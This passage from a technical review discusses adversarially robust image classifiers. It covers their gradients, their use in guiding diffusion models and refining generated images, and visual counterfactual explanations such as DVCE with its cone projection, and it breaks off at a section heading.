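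This limits what the account can explain about diffusion guidance, which follows $\nabla\log p(y\mid x)$. The term $p_\theta(x)$ cancels out of that gradient, and the diffusion model supplies a much better density of its own. The account is more useful for images made with a classifier alone, where the class scores are the only source of information about natural images.

### Training for aligned gradients

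Aligned gradients might also produce robustness, not just result from robust training. The 2020 paper *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* gave early evidence for this by using saliency maps to imitate adversarial changes during training. This improved robustness, and finer maps improved it more. But because the method imitates adversarial training, its results can't separate the effect of the gradients from the effect of the training.

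Ganz and colleagues separated the two by training only on unaltered images (apart from standard cropping and flipping). To the usual cross-entropy loss they added a term that rewards each class gradient for pointing in the same direction as a reference gradient $r(x,c)$:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_c\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xS_c(x),\,r(x,c)\big)\Big).$$

The cosine depends only on direction, so the term doesn't reward short gradients, which would make a classifier more robust by a different route.

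They tried several kinds of reference gradient. The simple ones point from the image $x$ to a representative of class $c$, which is either one arbitrary training image, the average of all training images of the class, or the image of that class most similar to $x$. The more principled one uses Bayes' rule and a diffusion model that works with or without class labels:

$$r(x,c)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid c)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t).$$

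The noise level $t$ has to be moderate. With too much noise, the reference no longer relates to the image, and with too little, the two terms are almost identical and their difference is not meaningful.

The first test of the idea used points in a plane, all on one straight line, in six clusters that alternated between two classes. Neighbouring cluster centres were about 45 units apart. A small network trained in the ordinary way classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran close to the line, and attacks of length 15 reduced its accuracy to zero. A network trained with reference gradients pointing to the nearest example of the other class had a boundary that crossed the line between clusters, and its accuracy under attack was 75.5%. The ordinary network failed because its training data did not determine how it should classify points off the line, as the off-manifold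 account would predict.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on photographs. Each cell lists the percentage of correct answers on unchanged images, then under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On the first three datasets, the attacks could make a change of length up to 0.5 to each image.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | References from class averages | References from a diffusion model | Adversarial training |
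|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6 / 0.0 | 81.4 / 47.3 | 78.6 / 55.4 | 86.8 / 60.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 19.9 | 55.9 / 29.3 | 58.1 / 30.5 |
| STL | 82.6 / 0.0 | 70.7 / 58.9 | 74.8 / 66.0 | 55.0 / 46.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 61.2 / 2.4 | 50.0 / 19.2 | 57.4 / 25.2 | not tested |

Training for alignment made the network robust on every dataset, and references from the diffusion model gave more robustness than class averages. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the method clearly beat adversarial training, which needs a lot of data. It also beat adversarial training with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack was 61.0% compared with 43.0%. Adversarial training kept a large advantage when the attack and the training both limited the change to each colour value to 8/255. In that setting, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 37.6% with adversarial training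 and 24.0% with diffusion references.

Raising $\lambda$ made the network more robust. Judged by eye, it also made the changes along the network's gradients look more like the target class. Adding the alignment term to existing adversarial training methods improved robustness by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points.

It is less clear that *perceptual* alignment causes the robustness. On CIFAR-10, references that pointed to one arbitrary photograph per class gave 46.6% under attack, almost as much as class averages. Such a gradient is a cross-fade, and few people would say that it shows the features of the class. There is a simple geometric reason why it could still help. The vector from $x$ to a representative $r_c$ is the gradient of

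$$-\tfrac12\lVert x-r_c\rVert^2.$$

A classifier with exactly these class gradients everywhere, and no other differences between its scores, would choose the class with the nearest representative. To change its answer, an attacker would have to move the image a long way, past the halfway point between two representatives. This would be true even if the representatives were pictures of static. A real network is far from this ideal, but some of the robustness may come from the consistency of the gradients rather than from what they show. The diffusion references did even better, so the content of the gradients probably matters too.

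Alignment and robustness are therefore correlated but not equivalent. A classifier that ignores its input is perfectly robust but has no gradient to align. Conversely, a classifier could have an aligned gradient without being robust. If it responded only to stripes and switched from "horse" to "zebra" at a contrast too faint to see, it could classify ordinary photographs well and its gradient would show stripes, but an invisible change would fool it. These examples are artificial, but in trained networks too, alignment declines when robustness is excessive, and the two are not correlated for single ImageNet images.

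### How much of image space does a class occupy?

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* adds a further geometric explanation. It considers all the inputs to which a network gives a class a probability above 0.9, and estimates in how many directions this region extends. To sample the region, one starts from random static and follows the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. The effective number of dimensions comes from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their main directions:

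$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10.

Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class occupy a region of about $d=10$ dimensions, while the region a standard network assigns to a class has about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Across 18 networks, $d$ fell as robustness rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust. A region that extends in almost every direction comes close to every possible image. The average squared distance from a random image to a flat $d$-dimensional region, ignoring the region's limited extent, is about $(3072-d)/6$, which is 512 for a single point but only 2 for $d=3060$. Following the gradient into such a region therefore takes only a tiny change, which need not produce any recognizable feature.

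Only a few of the samples were recognisable. A network with 43% accuracy under attack produced what looked like noise for every class. One with 60% produced a recognisable dog and horse, and one with 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, all from the classes with the fewest dimensions. These results seem to conflict with the aligned gradients that Aggarwal and colleagues found in much less robust networks, but they started from photographs. How meaningful a gradient looks depends partly on the starting image. This favours diffusion guidance, which can pass the classifier a denoised image instead of noise.

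The link between dimension and robustness is partly a product of the method. Every sample begins as static, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change raises the probability to 0.9, the sample is still mostly static and the measured dimension stays high. A robust network requires a longer path, which can replace more of the static. The dimension may therefore be as much a measure of robustness as an explanation of it.

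### What remains unexplained

The linear model explains why a robust gradient can trace the object in a photograph, as long as the network behaves almost linearly. The off-manifold account explains more of the evidence, including why penalties, noise and adversarial attacks have similar effects, and why alignment gets worse when a classifier stops responding to the differences between real images. The density account explains why repeated steps that increase a class score can produce an image, and why raw scores work better for this than the cross-entropy loss.

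None of these accounts explains why the effect extends so far from the training images. Santurkar and colleagues allowed changes to ImageNet images more than ten times as large as those allowed in training. The off-manifold theorem holds only for very small changes, and adversarial training doesn't constrain the energy that far from the training images. The network has to generalize from what it learned near photographs to images unlike them, and how well it does this probably depends on its design as well as its training.

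The theories also leave human vision out of the mathematics, which covers only distances, manifolds and densities. Their only link to people is the assumption that the features that survive adversarial training are the ones people use. Ganz and colleagues suggest that this is because people, too, ignore changes unrelated to the features that define an object. But the metamer experiments showed that ignoring the same small changes as people doesn't guarantee that a classifier will agree with them about large ones.

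## Does a robust classifier guide image generation better?

If robust classifiers have more meaningful gradients, a diffusion model guided by one should generate better images. Kawar and colleagues tested this by replacing the classifier in Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model with a robust one. The images improved slightly. Other researchers later got better scores with ordinary classifiers by changing how the sampler uses the gradient.

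### Training a robust classifier on noisy images

Robust ImageNet classifiers already existed, but Kawar and colleagues argued that none of them would fit, because they had learned only from photographs without diffusion noise and didn't receive the step number $t$ as a second input. (The one-step denoised estimate is a way around both problems.)

Kawar and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier to be both noise-aware and robust. Each training example goes through four steps:

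1. Take a labelled photograph, pick a noise level $t$ at random, and add that much Gaussian noise.
2. Check the classifier's answer. If it is already wrong, skip the attack.
3. Otherwise, attack the noisy image with PGD, using at most seven steps of size 0.083 and keeping the total change within a Euclidean length of 0.5. Stop as soon as the answer is wrong.
4. Train the classifier on the resulting image with the correct label.

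The early stop matters most at the start of training. An untrained classifier gets almost every image wrong, so almost no images are attacked and it learns almost entirely from images with only Gaussian noise added. As it improves, more images are attacked and the attacks take more steps, so the task gets harder gradually. Without the stop, full attacks on top of heavy noise could keep the classifier from learning.

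The stop also has a side effect that Kawar and colleagues don't discuss. At the highest noise levels there is nothing left to recognise, so the classifier keeps failing and is rarely attacked. Most of the adversarial training must therefore happen at lower noise levels, which is probably an advantage because the denoiser removes less adversarial noise there.

The attacks are mild. A 128 by 128 pixel image has 49,152 colour values, so a change of length 0.5 moves a typical value by less than one brightness level. When the image and the Gaussian noise have equal weight, the noise has a length of about 157, more than 300 times that of the attack. Kawar and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy under attack, so it is hard to say how robust it became.

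At several noise levels, the robust classifier's gradients for a handful of ImageNet photographs showed more of the object and less noise than those of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier. Large changes towards a chosen class also produced images that looked more like that class.

### Results on ImageNet

Kawar and colleagues generated 50,000 images, 50 for each ImageNet class, with Dhariwal and Nichol's label-trained diffusion model and 250 sampling steps. They tried guidance scales of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 for their robust classifier, and 1 worked best. For the standard classifier they used 0.5, which Dhariwal and Nichol had found best.

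| | No guidance | Standard guidance (scale 0.5) | Robust guidance (scale 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Standard guidance achieves 96% of the total reduction in FID, and the robust classifier provides the remaining 4%, a drop of 0.12. Each FID score comes from a single set of images, with no estimate of how much it would vary between runs.

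The robust classifier's images are more realistic by these measures but less varied. A higher guidance scale alone could explain this, since it trades variety for realism with any classifier. An appendix to the paper allows a fairer comparison by giving precision and recall for both classifiers at the same scales.

| Guidance scale | Standard: precision | Standard: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
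|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

At equal scales, the robust classifier is never worse on either measure. Equal scales don't guarantee equally strong guidance, because one classifier's gradients may be longer, but we can also use the table to compare the classifiers at equal precision. At a precision of 0.86, recall, which measures variety, is 0.47 with the robust classifier and only 0.37 with the standard one. This comparison is better evidence for robust guidance than the FID. It also fits the idea that much of the effect of strong guidance by a standard classifier is wasted on noise.

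Kawar and colleagues point out that a scale of 1, the best for their classifier, is also the one that theory recommends. But that recommendation is for a diffusion model without labels. A label-trained model already follows the score for the chosen class, and by Bayes' rule, ideal guidance at scale $s$ changes the total direction to

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)+s\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=(1+s)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-s\,\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

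This is the correct direction only for $s=0$. Any larger scale exaggerates whatever distinguishes the class. If that improves the images, it does so by making them more typical or by compensating for the diffusion model's errors, so the best scale has to be found by experiment.

The choice of baseline also helps explain why the gain is small. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier was trained on noisy images, which Kawar and colleagues note makes gradients somewhat easier to interpret. Their experiment therefore measures what adversarial training adds to training on noise. It doesn't include a classifier with neither kind of training, like the one in the ladybug example. The two ImageNet classifiers share a design but come from separate training runs, so other differences in training may also have affected the result.

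### What viewers preferred

Because FID can improve without the images looking better, Kawar and colleagues also ran a survey. They generated 200 pairs of images. The standard classifier guided one image in each pair and the robust classifier guided the other, with the same class and random seed. Participants saw the two images in random order with the class name, and chose the one that was more realistic and closer to the description, or answered "same". Of the 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the standard one.

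Leaving out "same" answers, a majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs (123) and the standard classifier's in 31.5% (63), a difference too large to attribute to chance. Kawar and colleagues also give results for stricter majorities. The row for a 60% majority lists 51.0% for the robust classifier, 28.5% for the standard one and 28.5% for no preference, which adds up to 108%. One of the two 28.5% figures is probably a copying error and should be 20.5%, but the robust classifier leads in either case.

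More seriously, if the survey used the same scales as the other comparisons, as the paper implies, the robust images benefited from stronger guidance, and participants judging one pair at a time couldn't notice the loss of variety. A survey with both classifiers at the same precision or recall would have been more informative. The preference also wasn't universal. Kawar and colleagues show several cases where the standard classifier's image had better lighting, colour or focus.

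On CIFAR-10, where they trained both classifiers themselves, the effect almost disappears. The diffusion model had an FID of 7.67 without guidance, 7.62 with the best standard guidance and 7.58 with the best robust guidance. The robust classifier was slightly ahead at every scale they tried, but these differences are tiny compared with the 0.24 change in FID from training the diffusion model for another 100,000 iterations.

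They also tried 15 combinations of attack size and number of attack steps on CIFAR-10. At a guidance scale of 0.25, the resulting classifiers gave FIDs between 7.60 and 7.67, compared with 7.65 for the standard classifier. The largest attacks had almost no benefit. This would fit the finding that too much robustness harms gradients, but the differences are too small to confirm it.

### Refining finished images

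Two of the same researchers, Ganz and Elad (2021), had earlier used a robust classifier in a simpler way. Their method, *BIGRoC*, starts from a finished image from any generator and runs targeted PGD on it to raise the probability of its intended class. It takes seven steps and keeps the result within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. If the intended class is unknown, it uses the classifier's prediction, with a correction that stops a few classes from dominating.

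An existing robust classifier is suited to refining finished images because they contain no diffusion noise. For BIGRoC, Ganz and Elad used one adversarially trained ResNet-50 in all their ImageNet experiments, and they needed only the images, not the generator. But refinement comes too late to change much of the picture. Guidance acts while the large shapes are still forming, and the diffusion model keeps correcting the image after each guidance step. BIGRoC has no such correction, so any noise that a bad gradient adds stays in the image.

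This makes it a useful test of different classifiers. Ganz and Elad refined the same 50,000 ImageNet images from Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model, whose FID was 2.97, with three of them:

| Classifier used for refinement | FID |
|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 3.19 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier | 2.77 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 2.53 |

The standard classifier made the images worse, and the robust one improved them most. The noise-aware classifier was at a disadvantage because it had already guided these images and may have had less left to improve. A second table in the paper gives a different FID, 2.75, for what appears to be the same refinement with the robust classifier, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. That figure would put the robust classifier practically level with the noise-aware one.

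For these images $\varepsilon$ was 1.5, which means a typical colour value changed by less than two brightness levels, though the changes can concentrate in a few places. Ganz and Elad found that the changes mostly sharpened edges and textures and increased contrast. In a survey on 100 pairs, 56.07% of 1,038 answers favoured the refined image and 19.17% the original. The survey asked "Which image looks better?", so the answers may mainly reflect a preference for sharper pictures.

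The survey and the standard classifier's results both suggest that the drop in FID after PGD refinement partly reflects a real improvement in the images. Some of the drop may be an artifact, because the refinement looks very much like an adversarial attack on the Inception network used to compute FID, with the robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate model. But if a transferred attack explained the whole drop, refining with the standard classifier should also have lowered FID, and it raised FID instead.

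Weaker generators gained much more. On CIFAR-10, one simple generator improved from an FID of 29.26 to 8.89. For another, Ganz and Elad found that a classifier with no adversarial training lowered FID from 22.32 to 19.71, while the one with the strongest adversarial training lowered it to 15.87. Evidently, even a standard classifier can help when the original images are poor.

Refinement alone improves images less than standard guidance does. It lowered the FID of images from the unguided diffusion model from 5.91 to 4.41, while standard guidance achieves 2.97. *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024) applies the same kind of refinement to consistency models, which are related to diffusion models but need very few steps.

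### Better results from ordinary classifiers

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, tested how well publicly available classifiers can guide image generation. They used a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 trained without adversarial or noise-aware methods, and made four changes. The table shows how each change affected FID. They measured FID on 10,000 images, which gives higher values than the usual 50,000.

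| Change | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the one-step estimate instead of the noisy image | 8.61 | 7.17 |
| Replace the network's ReLU units with smoother ones | 7.17 | 6.61 |
| Give less weight to the other classes | 6.20 | 5.27 |
| Strengthen guidance in the middle of sampling | 5.57 | 5.24 |

The second change needs no retraining. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero. Ma and colleagues replaced it with the Softplus function,

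$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big),$$

which rounds off the corner. They used $\beta=3$; larger values come closer to a ReLU.

The third change deals with the way guidance fades once the classifier is confident. Ma and colleagues gave the two parts of the log-probability separate weights, called temperatures:

$$\tau_1 S_y(x)-\log\sum_c e^{\tau_2 S_c(x)}.$$

With $\tau_1=\tau_2=1$, this is the usual $\log p(y\mid x)$, whose gradient is zero when the classifier is certain of class $y$. They kept $\tau_1=1$ and lowered $\tau_2$ to 0.5, which makes the gradient in that case $(\tau_1-\tau_2)\nabla S_y$, or half the gradient of the raw class score. In their pictures of a dog, the ordinary gradient faded over the last 50 steps, while the new one traced the dog's outline more and more clearly.

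A simple case shows why this might also improve the direction. If each class is a Gaussian cloud with unit covariance and centre $\mu_c$, then

$$\nabla_x\log p(x,y)=\mu_y-x,\qquad \nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\mu_y-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\mu_c.$$

The first gradient moves an image to the centre of the class and stops there. The second moves it away from the other classes and can carry it past the centre to where real images are rare. However, a ResNet's raw score isn't a true log-density. With unequal temperatures, a function $g(x)$ added to every class score also no longer cancels, because $(\tau_1-\tau_2)\nabla g$ remains. The method therefore relies partly on something that training doesn't determine, although it works in practice.

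On the usual 50,000 images, with the same diffusion model and number of steps as Kawar and colleagues, the results were clearly better than theirs:

| Guidance | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 5.91 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier | 2.97 |
| Kawar and colleagues' robust classifier | 2.85 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.43 |
| ResNet-50, Ma and colleagues | 2.36 |
| ResNet-101, Ma and colleagues | 2.19 |

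Classifier-free guidance uses no classifier. It takes the difference between a diffusion model's predictions with and without the class label as the guidance direction.

Robustness is not necessary for a good FID. But the table doesn't show that standard classifiers are better guides than robust ones, because Ma and colleagues tuned the whole procedure while Kawar and colleagues changed only the classifier and its scale. The temperatures and the new schedule could also be applied to a robust classifier, but neither paper tries this. Ma and colleagues also didn't ask people to compare the images. Their guides and Inception are all standard ImageNet classifiers, so part of the improvement may come from adversarial patterns that transfer between such networks.

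Ma and colleagues attribute their success mainly to *calibration*. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. They measure calibration error by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, and then averaging over the sampling steps. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier had a calibration error of 0.51 and an FID of 8.27 on 10,000 images, while the unmodified ResNet had 0.35 and 7.17. Using the ResNet for the noisy steps and Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier for the last 50 gave 0.28 and 6.94.

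They also prove that accurate probabilities imply accurate gradients if the classifier is smooth enough. The proof relies heavily on this smoothness, which rules out the small, steep ripples that an ordinary loss permits. Calibration is also a weaker condition than having accurate probabilities. With 1,000 equally common classes, a classifier that gave every class a probability of 0.1% for every image would be perfectly calibrated, but its gradient would be zero.

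### Work since 2025

In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) extended the method of Ma and colleagues, again without a robust classifier. They observed that for the quarter of images with the highest classifier confidence, the class probability was close to 1 during most of sampling. To keep guidance active, they added a penalty for distance between the classifier's probabilities and a fixed target distribution. The target spreads 90% of the probability evenly over all classes and adds the remaining 10% to the desired class, so a classifier that puts all its probability on one class never matches it.

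With the ResNet-101, the best version lowered FID from 2.19 to 2.13, at a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.60. Javid and colleagues call the gain from robust guidance "a minor improvement". The robust classifier has a worse FID, but its precision of 0.82 is higher than that of any version they tested, so its images are less varied rather than less realistic.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses adversarial training differently. Flow matching turns noise into an image by following a learned path, and running a real image backwards along that path shows what the intermediate stages should look like. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these stages from those produced during generation, then used its gradient to correct the generated ones. On CIFAR-10, corrections at five stages lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable and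 further corrections didn't help reliably.

A separate network that estimates the score did slightly better, with an FID of 3.37, and needed half as many network evaluations per correction. The classifier also has only two classes, neither of which is a kind of object. The experiment is evidence that adversarial training can make guidance more stable, but not that the gradients show anything a person would recognise.

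### What good samples say about a classifier

A low FID means that the guiding gradient works well with the diffusion model. The result at high guidance scales is the most relevant to explanation, because changing an image's class also requires strong guidance. At these scales, images guided by the robust classifier lost less variety than those guided by the standard one for the same realism.

However, the diffusion model in all the ImageNet guidance experiments here also receives the class label. It can draw a recognisable corgi without a classifier, so the features in the finished picture may not come from the classifier. Augustin and colleagues avoided this problem by using a diffusion model that doesn't receive class labels.

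FID can get worse when images accurately show what a classifier has learned. Santurkar and colleagues' horse-and-zebra classifier, for example, appears to associate horses with blue sky. If guidance by this classifier reproduced that association, the images would contain too much sky, and their FID would get worse.

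## How can a robust classifier help to explain one that is not robust?

A robust classifier can be explained using its own gradient alone, but a standard classifier cannot, so Augustin and colleagues add a second, adversarially robust classifier called the *robust surrogate*. They turn the surrogate's gradient until it lies within a fixed angle of the gradient of the target, the classifier being explained, and use the result to guide a diffusion model. Their method grew out of two earlier ones that worked only for robust classifiers.

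### Counterfactuals from a robust classifier alone

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, defined a visual counterfactual without a generative model. Among all images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$, it is the one to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the new class $y$:

$$x^{(y)}=\underset{z\in[0,1]^d,\ \lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;p(y\mid z).$$

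On a standard network, this search reached a very high probability almost immediately and added only fine noise. The researchers left out a generative model because they wanted the classifier itself to have learned which changes are meaningful. Nothing in the resulting picture comes from a second network, which is an advantage for an explanation.

Ordinary adversarial training has a weakness here, since the resulting classifiers can be very confident about images that show no feature of the predicted class. The paper's training method, RATIO, therefore adds a second term for images that belong to none of the classes:

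$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon_o}L(\theta,x+\delta,\text{uniform})\Big].$$

The first term is standard adversarial training. The second trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on an unrelated image, even after the worst allowed change. On CIFAR-10, a RATIO classifier correctly classified 93.5% of unaltered images and 70.5% under attacks of length 0.5. Adversarial training alone, at the same strength, gave 94.0% and 65.0%. Adding the second term also lowered the average confidence on unrelated images from 55.2% to 33.9%, which made a high probability a better sign that features of the class had appeared. In the counterfactuals, cats gained pointed ears and deer gained antlers. On Restricted ImageNet the right features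 also appeared, but they often didn't line up, and a viewer could tell the picture was synthetic.

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, moved to the full ImageNet and found another problem. With a limit on Euclidean distance, the changes spread over the whole picture, including the background. They replaced it with a limit on

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p=1.5.$$

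The effect of $p$ follows from the best change for a linear score with gradient $g$. As long as no colour value reaches its upper or lower limit, this change is

$$|\delta_i|\ \propto\ |g_i|^{1/(p-1)}.$$

For the Euclidean distance, $p=2$, each pixel's change is proportional to its gradient. For $p=1.5$, it is proportional to the gradient's square, so a pixel with ten times the gradient changes a hundred times as much. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole change goes into a few pixels. Using $p=1$ turned single pixels into garish dots. When Boreiko and colleagues changed a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the changes lay on average 78 pixels outside the dog with $p=2$ and about 3 pixels outside it with $p=1.5$.

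PGD can't be used with this limit, because nobody has an efficient way to find the nearest allowed image for $p=1.5$. Boreiko and colleagues used the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. Each step finds the allowed image $s^k$ that would be best if the log-probability were linear, then moves part of the way towards it:

$$x^{k+1}=(1-\gamma^k)\,x^k+\gamma^k s^k.$$

An average of two allowed images is also allowed, so the search stays within the allowed region. This version of the search lowers $\gamma^k$ automatically when progress stalls, so $\gamma^k$ doesn't need tuning for each classifier. The search ran for 75 steps from each of five random starts.

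Eighteen machine-learning researchers then judged counterfactuals for 94 images. For each picture they could say that it looked realistic, that it had gained meaningful features of the new class, or that the changes were subtle but understandable.

| Distance limit | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| $p=1.5$ | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| $p=2$ | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

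Pictures made with $p=1.5$ were more realistic and more subtle than those made with $p=2$, and about equally meaningful. Still, in most answers, people did not call them realistic. A search over pixels cannot rearrange a scene. When the target was a crutch, the search painted one over a flagpole, and it couldn't turn a football into a tennis ball because black and white pixels are too far from yellow.

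The larger limitation is that the method explains only robust classifiers. The ImageNet network that Boreiko and colleagues used classified 57.5% of images correctly, compared with 76.0% for a standard ResNet-50. Few people would deploy the less accurate network, and its counterfactuals don't explain the more accurate one. The method again produced high confidence in the target class without visible features of that class when applied directly to the standard ResNet-50.

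Their tests also suggest which robust classifiers make good surrogates. The best pictures came from networks they had fine-tuned to resist changes measured by several distances at once. Accuracy under attack did not reliably predict picture quality. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with random noise instead of attacks, classified 71.4% of images correctly under attacks of length 0.5, yet its counterfactuals showed few features of the new class. A network adversarially trained with a perceptual distance reached 62.4% and produced strong artefacts.

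### Guiding the diffusion model

A diffusion model can repaint an object that pixel changes would only cover up, but the edit has to balance showing the target class against staying close to the original photograph. Boreiko and colleagues tried this with an adapted Blended Diffusion, the image-editing method from which the diffusion counterfactuals take their one-step estimate. Turning a cougar into a cheetah worked best with a weight of 0.2 on the distance from the original. Turning a fig into a pineapple needed 0.025, and none of the weights they tried turned a coral reef into a valley.

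Augustin and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. When they changed a weasel into a guinea pig with Blended Diffusion, six combinations of weights gave the new class probabilities anywhere between 0.05 and 0.97. Their own method, *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* or DVCE, works with one fixed setting because it controls the length of each gradient. It takes 200 steps for the full diffusion process and uses the last 100:

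1. Add noise to the original photograph $x_{\text{orig}}$ up to the halfway step. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the photograph then has a weight of 0.28 and the noise a weight of 0.96, so little more than the coarse layout survives.
2. Run the diffusion network, which receives no class label. It supplies the mean $\mu_\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the next step, and the one-step denoised estimate $\hat{x}_0$.
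3. Pass $\hat{x}_0$ to the target classifier and to the robust surrogate. For each, compute the gradient of the new class's log-probability with respect to the noisy image $x_t$.
4. Project the surrogate's gradient onto a cone around the target's gradient. Call the result $g_{\text{cone}}$. (If the target classifier is itself robust, skip the surrogate and use the target's gradient.)
5. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{dist}}$ of the distance between $\hat{x}_0$ and $x_{\text{orig}}$, which is the sum of absolute pixel differences.
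6. Scale both gradients to length 1 and combine them:

$$g=0.1\,\frac{g_{\text{cone}}}{\lVert g_{\text{cone}}\rVert}-0.15\,\frac{g_{\text{dist}}}{\lVert g_{\text{dist}}\rVert}.$$

7. Draw the next image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta+\Sigma\,\lVert\mu_\theta\rVert\,g$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Return to the second step until no noise is left.

A vector of length 1 with 196,608 colour values has a typical entry of only 1/443. Multiplying it by $\lVert\mu_\theta\rVert$, the length of the image, scales its entries to a fixed fraction of the image's own values for any classifier, however steep its gradient.

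The distance term has the larger weight, and it doesn't weaken as the picture approaches the original, because absolute differences have the same slope whether they are large or small. It has a lot to restore, since the starting noise has destroyed most of the fine detail that the finished picture should share with the photograph. Augustin and colleagues chose these settings by eye, comparing distance weights from 0.05 to 0.25 and starting points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way into the noise. The added noise is random, so different runs give slightly different pictures of the same change.

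They report two kinds of failure. One is blurring, and the other occurs when the new class looks too different from the original object, so they mostly chose pairs of related classes, such as a mosque and a stupa.

### The cone projection

Let $v$ be the target classifier's gradient and $w$ the robust surrogate's. The target's gradient is the axis of the cone and stays where it is, while the surrogate's gradient moves. The cone contains every direction within an angle $\alpha=30^\circ$ of $v$. If $w$ already lies inside it, the method uses $w$ unchanged. Otherwise, it first removes the part of $w$ that runs along $v$,

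$$w_\perp=w-\frac{\langle w,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}\,v,$$

then builds the direction of length 1 on the edge of the cone,

$$u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert},$$

and finally projects $w$ onto that direction:

$$g_{\text{cone}}=\langle u,w\rangle\,u.$$

Two dimensions are enough to show the calculation. Let both gradients have length 1 and lie $60^\circ$ apart, with $v=(1,\,0)$ and $w=(0.5,\,0.87)$. The part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$ is $(0,\,0.87)$, which becomes $(0,\,1)$ at length 1. Then

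$$u=0.87\,(1,\,0)+0.5\,(0,\,1)=(0.87,\,0.5),\qquad \langle u,w\rangle=0.87,\qquad g_{\text{cone}}=(0.75,\,0.43).$$

The result lies $30^\circ$ from each gradient. Scaling it to length 1, as the sixth step of the method does, gives $u$ again.

That scaling has an important consequence. Whenever the gradients are more than $30^\circ$ apart, the factor $\langle u,w\rangle$ affects at most the sign of the class direction. Apart from that sign, the direction is always the same mixture:

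$$0.87\times(\text{target's unit gradient})+0.5\times(\text{surrogate's unit orthogonal part}).$$

The angle between the two gradients is probably too wide for the cone in most cases. To fall inside it, they need a cosine similarity above 0.87, whereas random vectors with this many entries are almost exactly perpendicular. The gradients of two separately trained networks, one standard and one robust, are unlikely to be so closely aligned.

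The projection mainly adds a component from the surrogate to each step. Augustin and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce the noise in the target's gradient, but it does so only slightly, because the mixture still includes that gradient at 87% of full strength, along with its noise. Since the diffusion model has no class label, visible features of the new class can now come from either classifier.

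A smaller component can dominate the picture if it points the same way at every step. Suppose the surrogate's part is steady while the target's part is noise that changes direction at each step. Over 100 equal steps, the surrogate's contribution adds up to $0.5\times100=50$, but the target's adds up to only about $0.87\times\sqrt{100}=8.7$. Real gradients lie somewhere between these extremes. The target's gradient must have a steady part too, since without projection it raised the ladybug's "weevil" probability to 0.99, but that part was almost invisible.

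The cone directly limits the angle between the gradient used for guidance and the target's gradient, which matters because the surrogate can be wrong about the class. Adding the two gradients with fixed weights would have been simpler, but the angle would then depend on how far apart they are. Augustin and colleagues used the same multiple-distance ResNet-50 as Boreiko and colleagues, which has an accuracy of 57.5%. It helped them explain more accurate classifiers, including a large EfficientNet with an accuracy of 86.6%.

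### Does every step raise the target's score?

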